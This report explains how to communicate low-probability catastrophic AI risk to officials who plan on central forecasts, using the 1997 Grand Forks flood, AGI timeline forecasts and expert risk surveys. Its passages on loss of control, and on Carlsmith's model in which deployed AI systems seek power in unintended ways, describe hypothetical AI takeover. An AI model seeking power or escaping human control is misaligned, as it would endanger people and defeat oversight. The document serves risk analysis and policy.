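# Communicating low-probability catastrophic AI risk to decision-makers who plan on central forecasts

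## What a central forecast is and what it leaves out

Some researchers and some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm above some very high threshold, such as the death of a large part of humanity or a permanent loss of human control. The threshold varies between studies, so a probability of catastrophe means little unless the speaker says how much harm counts as one. Many of the ministers, officials, legislators and company boards who would have to act on such a warning regard the chance as small. They also tend to plan on a central forecast, which is a single value that an institution assumes for planning, usually the outcome it thinks most likely or the middle of the range. Communicating the risk means explaining a small chance of very great harm to people who plan this way, so that they can judge whether it calls for action.

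### The Red River flood of 1997

Flood forecasters faced the same difficulty long before AI. In April 1997, the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, after weeks of warning. The US National Weather Service later used the flood as a case study in estimating and communicating uncertainty, as its director of strategic planning explained in MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007).

The agency issued a numerical outlook on 28 February, earlier than usual because a record flood looked possible. It put the crest, the river's highest level, at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and at 49 feet if a normal amount fell. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* shows that forecasters ran no scenario with above-normal precipitation. The city's levees could hold back 52 feet of water, which was 49 feet plus a three-foot safety margin, according to FEMA's fact sheet *1997 Grand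 Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022). The river crested at 54.35 feet. The flooding killed nobody directly, but it damaged 83% of the city's homes, and nine in ten of the 52,500 residents left. The National Weather Service's survey of the disaster (1998) put the damage along the American part of the river at about $4 billion, $3.6 billion of it in and around Grand Forks and East Grand Forks, the town on the opposite bank.

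Yet 49 feet was a reasonable central forecast. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, a chapter of the same survey, reports that the river reached or passed the higher figure in six of the 12 outlooks issued for East Grand Forks between 1980 and 1997. An official who knew that record would have read 49 feet as a level the river had an even chance of passing. Information on the size of past errors was also available. *El Niño Policy Issues*, from the online textbook Oceanography in the 21st Century, draws on an analysis by the policy scholar Roger Pielke and puts those errors at about 10%, or 4.9 feet on a forecast of 49. The levees stood three feet above the forecast. Nate Silver, the American statistician, used the agency's track record to estimate a 35% chance that the river would top them, according to Chicago magazine, though he took the levees to be 51 feet high. The Old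 Farmer's Almanac's *World-Class Weather Blunders* goes a little far in reporting that the forecast counted as accurate by scientific standards, since the river crested about half a foot outside the 10% margin, but past errors should have led people to consider a miss of that size.

The people building the defences never received that error range. Pielke interviewed local decision-makers in May 1997 and found that some had read the two figures as a minimum and a maximum. Others took 49 feet as the maximum, as the *Grand Forks Herald* did in print on 8 April, and still others expected exactly 49 feet. Those who allowed for some error put it anywhere between one foot and six, and the outlook gave no margin of error against which they could check their estimates.

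The agency made matters worse by repeating the figure. It forecast 49 feet in February and again in March, and kept citing that number for a week after a blizzard on 5 and 6 April while its staff worked out the effect of the new snow. Many residents felt ready for 49 feet because it was only 0.2 feet above the 1979 record, a flood the city had survived. On 14 April the agency raised the forecast to 50 feet, and then raised it in steps of a foot or less until it reached 54 feet on the evening of the 18th. Crews kept raising the levees a foot at a time until it was too late to move men and material to the facilities and higher neighbourhoods they might still have saved.

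Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, blames both forecasters and officials. Forecasters communicated the uncertainty poorly, officials misunderstood it, and both held so firmly to what they thought most likely that neither gave proper thought to a worst case.

### A distribution in five rows

Suppose a city's engineers are estimating next year's flood damage and consider five outcomes possible.

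| Damage | Probability | Probability of this much or less | Damage × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | 40% | $0 |
| $10 million | 30% | 70% | $3 million |
| $20 million | 20% | 90% | $4 million |
| $50 million | 9% | 99% | $4.5 million |
| $5 billion | 1% | 100% | $50 million |

The outcomes and their probabilities form a distribution. Its mode, the single most likely outcome, is no damage. A percentile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. In this table, the reader finds it by going down the third column until the running total reaches that share. The 50th percentile, or median, is $10 million, and the 95th is $50 million. The tail is the far end of the distribution, where outcomes are unlikely and some are very costly. The tail here is the $5 billion flood. The mean is the average of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. When the outcomes are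 losses, the mean is also the expected loss. It is $61.5 million, the sum of the last column.

So the city's central forecast could be zero, $10 million or $61.5 million, depending on whether it uses the mode, the median or the mean. If it plans on the mode or the median, it is right about what will probably happen. In 99 years out of 100, the damage will be $50 million or less. But the remaining 1% of years account for four-fifths of the expected loss.

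If the engineers then find that the chance of the $5 billion flood is 2% and the chance of no damage is 39%, the expected loss rises to $111.5 million. The mode, the median and even the 95th percentile stay the same, as they would if the worst flood cost ten times as much. An official who receives only the median cannot detect either change.

Real forecasts about AI can be just as lopsided. Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines* examines one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, who forecast when an AI system will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval (from the 10th percentile to the 90th) runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The essay argues that most people would hear a forecast of "four years" as "between three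 and five". Kokotajlo gives 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. A government that planned on the most likely term would be planning on something that he thinks will probably not happen. His forecast is about when a technology will arrive, not the chance of a disaster, but reducing either to a central figure loses information in the same way.

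### Chance and ignorance

A probability can stand for two kinds of uncertainty. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates them using a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The next roll is uncertain both because chance determines which face lands up (aleatoric uncertainty) and because you don't know what is on the other three faces (epistemic uncertainty). The evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, because you know of one star, but the plausibility of a star is 4/6, because you can rule out only two faces. If you had to name a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen.

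The flood forecast for Grand Forks involved both chance and ignorance. Whether a blizzard would strike in April was a matter of chance, as far as anyone could tell in February. The forecasters were also ignorant of how high the river would stand at a record flow. They convert flow to height with a rating curve fitted to past measurements, but nobody had measured this river at such a level, so they extended the curve by calculation. Afterwards the agency compared the height implied by its model and the extended curve with the height the river reached, and found a gap of about 3.8 feet. It attributed 2.0 feet to the very gentle slope of the channel, 0.8 to the city's bridges and 0.4 to a peak in the flow that the model had missed, and could not explain the other 0.6. The forecasters' reference notes on the site did not describe the five bridges. The Army Corps of Engineers had a rating curve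 for high flows at Grand Forks, drawn up for a project it never built. A telephone call in March might have reduced some of the forecasters' ignorance, though no inquiry then could have settled whether the blizzard was coming.

A probability alone does not show how much the expert who gave it knows. Lohn suggests that experts divide their judgment into three shares that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. He then calculates the probability by dividing the first share by the sum of the first two. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 therefore has a probability of 25%, and so does one who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, although the first claims to know everything relevant and the second has almost nothing to go on. A minister would want to know which expert gave the estimate, if only because more research could change the second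 expert's answer a great deal. Lohn concedes that experts may judge these shares less accurately than probabilities, which they have more practice estimating. It is also hard to say what would make 0.996 a better measure of an expert's ignorance than 0.9.

### Why institutions plan on one number

Planning on a single value can still be reasonable. Building a levee or setting a budget requires a specific number. A single figure is also easier to put in a funding request than a probability curve, and the Army Corps used the February 1997 outlook to justify $8 million in early flood-fighting money. Organisations that work together also need a shared assumption. If the public works department and the hospital prepare for different crests, their plans will not fit together, and towns on opposite banks have the same problem.

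A central forecast also makes officials easier to hold accountable. An auditor can compare one number with what happened, while a wide range is hard to prove wrong and easy to abuse. Forethought's essay expects that many ministers who hear that the timing of advanced AI is deeply uncertain will choose whichever date suits them and justify it by saying that experts find it credible. The essay condemns this, comparing it to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. An institution that commits to the median at least prevents its officials from choosing the date that suits them.

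Users disagree about what they want. When the survey team asked people along the Red River how the agency should change its forecasts, some wanted a range and others a single best estimate. Some wanted a range only if it was narrow, about two feet. Some said they would use only the highest value in the range, and a few asked for the full set of probabilities.

A single number also works well for many decisions. In 1997, the National Weather Service's published outlooks for the other points were within one or two feet of the flood crest, and the agency judged its service acceptable everywhere except Grand Forks. An institution loses little by ignoring the rest of the distribution when outcomes cluster around the centre, overestimates do about as much harm as underestimates, and next year's plan can correct this year's error. Much of what government plans for meets these conditions, including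 school places and pension payments.

Publishing the distribution does not guarantee a better decision either. By 2009 the agency had the computing power to plot 57 possible crests for the Red River, up from a handful of scenarios in 1997, as MPR News' *Flood forecasting is a complicated business* (2009) shows. That spring the river at Fargo, upstream of Grand Forks, rose to a record 40.8 feet. The agency had given that level a chance of about 5%, but according to MPR News' *Myriad factors led to off-base Fargo-Moorhead flood predictions* (2013), the high water still surprised the city and set off an intense effort to hold it back. Emergency managers also still received single-number forecasts. Hoss (2013), in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management*, reported that their daily forecasts gave one expected level for each of the next four days, with an uncertainty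 of up to several feet.

### What is different about AI

The National Weather Service's *Red River Basin Outlook for River Flood Potential* (2023) derives the chance of passing each flood level from 69 years of past weather. There is no such record for AI catastrophe, and no set of past forecasts like the 12 earlier flood outlooks against which to check a forecaster. Lohn contrasts this with computer break-ins, which happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, and concludes that ignorance will remain the larger part of the uncertainty about existential risks from AI for some time.

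The harm might also be permanent. Grand Forks could rebuild, and the agency could revise its methods before the next flood. Some AI catastrophes would allow a similar recovery, but human extinction would not, and a lasting loss of control over AI systems might not either. Institutions usually discover that their central forecast left something out after a first failure, but in such cases they could not learn from it. Waiting for better evidence may not help. Forethought's essay argues that uncertainty about the arrival of transformative AI will probably not clear up until events are upon us, when only the crudest responses will remain. The levee crews of April 1997 had only such responses left by the time the forecast reached 54 feet.

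Finally, experts disagree on whether the probability is low. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a group of concerned experts put it at 25%. A central forecast cannot reflect this disagreement, because "no catastrophe" is the most likely outcome at any probability below one half. A government that plans on the most likely outcome will therefore make the same preparations whichever group is right.

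What counts as "low" is a matter of convention. The National Weather Service (2026) calls any chance of major flooding below 35% "low risk" in its January 2026 Red River outlook, and both groups' figures would count as low on that scale. In the phrase "low-probability catastrophic risk", "low" describes how the decision-maker sees the chance, and many of the people giving the warning would not use the word.

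## Finding out what the decision-maker's own forecast already allows for

An official who calls the chance of an AI catastrophe low is relying on some forecast, even if nobody has written it down. It may be a date for the arrival of powerful AI, a guess at how much damage such AI could do, or an adviser's remark. Anyone bringing a warning should find out what that forecast is before offering their own figures. When Pielke interviewed officials along the Red River after the flood, he found that some had read the same outlook as a range, some as a ceiling and others as an exact prediction. Asking the same questions in March could have exposed the misreadings while the crews still had time to build higher.

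### Four questions to ask first

1. Which decision is at stake? "AI risk" is not a decision, but whether to fund a testing institute is.
2. Over what period does the decision run, counting the time it takes to set the measure up?
3. Whose forecast does it rest on, and what exactly does that person expect to happen?
4. What would change the forecast, and would a different forecast change the decision?

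The answers to the first two questions determine the period over which the probability matters. An official planning a three-year budget needs a different figure from the same distribution than one working on a law that takes six years to pass and enforce. The answer to the third is often a date with no definition of the event, or a date that someone gave for a different event. The fourth can save a lot of effort, because better evidence about the probability won't help if an official would do the same thing at ten times the probability.

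"This isn't a priority for us" can mean at least four different things. The official may think a catastrophe is too improbable to plan for. They may accept that powerful AI is coming but expect the worst result to be something like a bad cyberattack, from which the country would recover. They may accept both the probability and the severity but think that nothing their government does would help, perhaps because the leading companies are abroad. Or they may think the problem belongs to another ministry. An official who believes their office has no power over AI companies needs to hear which power it holds, because hearing that the chance of catastrophe is 10% rather than 1% will not change what they do.

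One way to tell these views apart is to ask the official what they would do this year if they knew powerful AI would arrive in 2029. Someone who lists several measures probably disagrees about the probability or the date. Someone who would change nothing may expect little harm or see no useful measure, and a follow-up question can settle which. Someone who would call another department thinks it is that department's job. People often hold more than one of these views, and they may mention the most polite one first.

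### Accepting the median and reading the tail

In his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggests that many people who disagree about when AI will transform the world are describing different parts of the same distribution. Those who worry about AI stress that the transformation could happen within a few years, while more conservative people stress that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true of Ord's own forecast. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a one in five chance that it happens within five years.

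Suppose a minister says that powerful AI is twelve years off, so a testing institute that takes five years to build can wait until after the next election. An adviser can accept that date and ask by what year the minister thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that powerful AI will have arrived. This needs asking because two people with the same median of 2038 may disagree about how likely earlier dates are. If the minister is about as uncertain as Ord, the answer will be around 2029, and the chance that powerful AI arrives before an institute begun today is ready will be about 20%. If work starts in four years instead, the institute will open in 2035, and the chance that it opens too late will be somewhere between 20% and 50%. The minister can weigh that increase against the cost of starting now without changing the 2038 forecast. Deciding how large an increase would justify the cost takes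 a separate calculation.

The minister may instead give a narrow range, such as 2036 to 2040. The disagreement is then about how confident a forecast should be. Ord notes that in a set of leading estimates summarised by the research group Epoch AI in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for a narrow range to be reasonable, since anyone who holds one must assume that almost everyone whose estimate falls outside it is wrong. The argument applies equally to an activist who is sure of 2027.

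Officials who plan around electoral terms can read Kokotajlo's forecast the same way. His figures add up to a 63% chance of arrival by the end of the next American presidential term and a 76% chance by the end of the one after.

The same arithmetic can also support slow projects. Ord gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have any effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected, so it may still be the best use of the time. The same applies to the five-year institute. A communicator misrepresents the distribution by quoting only the early tail and letting the minister conclude that anything slower is pointless.

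### What the published forecasts are forecasting

An official who finds Ord's or Kokotajlo's forecasts too early may prefer a source with later ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April–May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions). The survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most mental work. The forecasting website Metaculus also asks its users when a "general AI system" will appear. The forecasters define the event differently.

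| Forecast | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years away |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | A single system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and several other tests | November 2030 | Middle half: March 2028 to October 2036 |
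| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Middle half: 2039 to 2065 |

The experts' median of 2050 assumes that the event happens before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by their answers on timing gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the Forecasting Research Institute reports the median answer to each question separately. Even so, an official who adopts the slowest forecast in the table has accepted about a one-in-five chance before 2040. The superforecasters gave the same 80% and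 a median of 2047.

Part of the gap between 2030 and 2050 comes from the definitions. The experts were forecasting a very demanding event, which counts only when most of a panel agrees it has happened. The Metaculus test requires less in some respects. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market question that copies the Metaculus criteria, describes a conversation in which human judges try to catch the system out using text, images and audio. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says these criteria are too strict because they depend on robotics, which lags behind, but also too loose because a system could pass without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. Metaculus users also forecast a "weakly general" system, with a median of September 2027, so changing the definition alone moves the site's forecast by three years.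 80,000 Hours adds that Metaculus seems to attract people with an unusual interest in AI.

The slower forecasts have been moving earlier. 80,000 Hours describes a 2022 survey, from before the release of ChatGPT, in which 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 on the Metaculus definition. The 2026 superforecasters' answers imply about 40% by 2047, although they were judging a different and probably harder event. Some evidence suggests the 2026 panel was still too cautious about the near future. The median expert predicted that, by the end of the year, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had already recorded 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Progress on software tasks is weak evidence about every other office job, so this doesn't refute a median of 2050.

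Governments that want an official source can turn to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write. It gives no date for AGI. It uses four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, developed:

- Progress stalls. AI quickly does tasks that take people hours, but remains unreliable and needs a lot of help.
- Progress slows. AI is a useful assistant with a good memory that cannot robustly learn new skills.
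- Progress continues. AI works like an expert collaborator and completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer.
- Progress accelerates. AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and pursues broad goals on its own.

The experts consider all four scenarios plausible, but there is little consensus on which is most likely. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so an official cannot read a percentile from them but can check which of the four a plan would still work in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does give figures for one kind of acceleration, from a pilot study on whether six years of AI progress would be compressed into two over the next few years. AI forecasting experts put the chance at 20% and superforecasters at 8%.

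The report draws on evidence published before December 2025. At that time, AI agents could complete half-hour software tasks with 80% success, and the length of the tasks they could complete that reliably was doubling about every seven months. The Mythos result of May 2026 was well ahead of this trend. It is evidence against the first scenario, in which rapid gains halt after 2025, though progress could still stall before 2030.

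### Two mistakes with a wide range

Ord expects some ministers who hear about this uncertainty to pick whichever credible date suits them. Nobody can disprove a date such as 2045, but planning only for that date treats every other date as impossible. The interviewer can point this out without arguing by asking the minister to write down the chance that AI arrives before the chosen date, and then asking what the plan does in that case. Ord wants governments to hedge by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world would be least prepared.

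The second mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to resolve, which Ord thinks probably won't happen in time. Recent forecasts support him only in part, because they have narrowed. In late October 2025 the Metaculus median for a general AI system was June 2033, and the middle half of the distribution ran from October 2028 to June 2045, according to the page for a companion question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). Less than a year later the middle half covered about eight and a half years, down from almost seventeen. The early end had moved closer to the present, which would have widened the range by itself, so all of the narrowing came from the late end. An official who had waited for a clearer forecast would have got one that showed less time left, although crowd forecasts can widen or move later again.

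Waiting can also be defensible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may adopt useless or harmful measures and governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. An official can reasonably wait for a particular piece of evidence if they can say what it is, when they will look for it and what they will do if it appears. The fourth interview question covers these three points. The safety report suggests monitoring tests on real-world tasks, the rate of algorithmic innovation and the appearance of new kinds of capability, and it calls contingency planning across several scenarios essential.

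A forecast quoted in a briefing also needs the date it was made. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's next update shortened its timelines only slightly.

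### When AI arrives and whether it does harm

None of these dates is a forecast of catastrophe. Ord's threshold is AI that *could* take over the world if its aims were wrong, and he leaves open whether they will be. Metaculus asks separately whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and its users put the chance at 1% while expecting AGI around 2030. That 1% is weak evidence, because only 168 people had answered, against about 1,900 for the date, and forecasters who correctly predicted extinction would not be alive to get credit for it. It also leaves out every catastrophe short of extinction.

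A rough estimate of the risk over a given period multiplies the chance that powerful AI arrives by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. An official who gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it arrives gets 1%. A colleague who gives 60% and 0.5% gets 0.3%. The first official's estimate is higher, even though they think AI is less likely to arrive in that time. A briefing on how quickly AI is improving would address the colleague's 60%, but their estimate is low mainly because of the 0.5%.

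This multiplication is valid only if the danger is the same whenever AI arrives. If Ord is right that the world would be least prepared for an early arrival, 5% may be too low for arrival in 2029 and too high for arrival in 2050. In that case, an official should give a separate figure for each date.

A forecast of when AGI will arrive also leaves out harm from less capable systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats malicious use separately from loss of control. It judged that the systems it examined lacked the capabilities to escape human control, but noted that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. An official who expects AGI in 2060 still needs an estimate of that risk.

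## Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe and stating where the number comes from

An official who accepts a date for powerful AI still needs an estimate of the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate that chance from past cases. Researchers instead ask people for their own estimates, a method called elicitation, and usually publish the median. The estimates range from far below 1% to 25%, so an official who hears one needs to know who gave it and what event they had in mind.

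### What forecasters said in 2022 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, 169 people took part. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts in various fields, including about 30 in AI. They refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and could win prizes for good reasoning. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the others would say and the best predictors scored highest.

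The organisers asked about catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, in which it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

The Forecasting Research Institute used the same threshold for a catastrophe when it surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' answers for two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

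| Who answered | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2026 | Catastrophe, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 | Catastrophe, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

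Two advisers may cite the same experts and still give different figures for AI risk, because the figure depends on the outcome and the period. In 2022, the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% and the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. The period matters even more, since they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%.

The 2026 estimate of 10% applies only if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and an adviser who leaves out that condition overstates what the experts believe. An official who gives rapid progress a one in five chance and otherwise expects slow progress should arrive at about 3.6%, which is a fifth of 10% plus four-fifths of the 2% estimate for slow progress. The 2022 experts gave an unconditional 12%, so the 2026 panel doesn't look more worried, although it consisted of different people.

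The superforecasters of 2022 gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing that many people by 2100, about twice their figure for AI. In 2026, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% if AI progresses rapidly, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. People who disagree about the probability may still agree about priorities. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

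### Why the forecasters did not converge

Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less and another quarter put it at 12% or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor point out that few participants changed their minds, even though they had months to argue and could earn money by persuading each other.

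The participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates. Among the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% for AI experts and 0.088% for superforecasters. A sceptical minister could reasonably cite this, but the expert figure comes from five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other, so a high score may reflect familiarity with the group rather than accuracy about the future.

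More evidence about AI, such as a new test result, might not close the gap either. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. For example, according to Lohn, the concerned group, which gave 25%, found it telling that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptical group, which gave 0.1%, thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

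### Why a lower threshold gives much higher figures

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert estimate of a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities will cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they were. The study questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy and privacy. Under the same assumption about companies and governments, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching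 that level within five years, with AI with dangerous capabilities ranked highest.

That is about 60 times the 0.35% that the tournament's AI experts gave for a catastrophe by 2030, but the two figures describe different events. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, and the financial threshold is lower still. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and five such years would total about $100 billion, though AI would account for only part of it. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very high answers can raise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than other experts, and that each rated only the risks in their own field. They also warn against treating the 18 risks as separate chances of disaster, since catastrophic outcomes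 are probably correlated.

In the institute's 2026 panel, the same people's estimates varied widely with the threshold for catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The experts' figures for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date were 1% and 5%.

Unlike the other surveys, the Delphi study also asked its experts to assume that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, and the estimate fell from 21.5% to 12%. An official can read the drop as a guess at how much such efforts would reduce the risk. The guess is very rough because the researchers did not specify the measures, and each expert may have imagined different ones.

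### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to inform policy. They consider the ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic and argue that none works for extinction risk.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Forecasters have suggested reference classes for human extinction from AI too, including the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these cases provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

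A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical process. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and what governments do, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

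That leaves the forecaster's track record, which Narayanan and Kapoor think cannot show whether someone exaggerates small risks. In their example, two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even an event with a one-in-a-million chance. They ask how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G.

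The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5% and does not happen. F gave a 99.5% probability to it not happening and scores −0.0050, while G gave 99% and scores −0.0101. The gap is small, and F and G differ only when the probability is below 1%, which is the case for one question in a hundred. If G's floor is ε, F's average advantage is of the order of ε on the affected questions and ε² over all questions, or about 0.0001 for G's floor of 0.01.

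Luck can easily hide an advantage of that size. The variance of scores across questions is about 0.1, so over N forecasts luck moves the difference between the two averages by about √(0.1/N). This falls well below 0.0001 only when N is around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, the advantage is only about ε³, and detecting it takes about a trillion forecasts.

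Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates err on the high side. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world. The forecasting community overlaps with the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction. Logarithmic scoring also gives unsure forecasters a reason to estimate high, because anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

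### What can be said in reply

The figure of a hundred million depends on comparing average scores over every question. An auditor could instead look only at the questions on which G said 1%. The true chances on those questions average 0.5%, so about 20 of the events would have happened after 4,000 such questions, compared with the 40 that G's forecasts implied. Luck would rarely produce a gap that large, so someone with thousands of settled questions on comparable risks could detect G's habit. Nobody has such questions for AI extinction, which makes the missing reference class a stronger objection than the scoring example. In any case, the tournament's superforecasters did not share G's habit, since they put extinction by 2030 at one in a million.

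The infinite penalty is also a weak reason to expect inflated forecasts of extinction, because no one would be left to impose it. The tournament's organisers rewarded long-range forecasters for predicting each other's answers, which gave them no particular reason to estimate high. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave these out because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their figures. That argument concerns political legitimacy and does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

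One reader of the essay questioned how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also have to help if it is high. Another reader raised a harder problem for forecasters. An estimate means little to an official unless the forecaster states what they assume everyone will do about the danger in the meantime, and most forecasters of AI catastrophe don't.

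Researchers have also begun to supply some of the missing theory by breaking a catastrophe into steps. Hadshar lists an early example by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who considered AI systems able to plan and pursue goals strategically, and estimated that by 2070:

- building such systems will be possible and affordable (65%);
- there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%);
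- it will be much harder to build ones that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%);
- some will then seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion (65%).

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 14%. Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe, which requires further steps, was 5%. Each input is still a judgment, but a critic can now say which one they think is wrong. For example, someone who would change the 40% to 5% and keep the other three gets 1.7%.

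Engineers have estimated the risk of nuclear accidents in a similar way since the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to examine how far the method can be applied to AI. The most developed models cover cyberattacks. Modellers multiply the number of attempts by the chance that an attacker completes every step and by the resulting damage, then estimate how much AI raises each figure. They can draw on past attacks, tests of AI systems and expert judgment.

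Reactor engineers can mostly list in advance the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system. Most current step-by-step models assume that the steps are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. If an attack has two steps with a 10% chance each, assuming independence gives a 1% chance that both succeed, but if the same weakness lets an attacker through both, the chance is nearer 10%. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be linked. Step-by-step models are a much better answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection for misuse such as cyberattacks than for loss of control, where there is little past evidence to put into them.

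### When the model may be wrong

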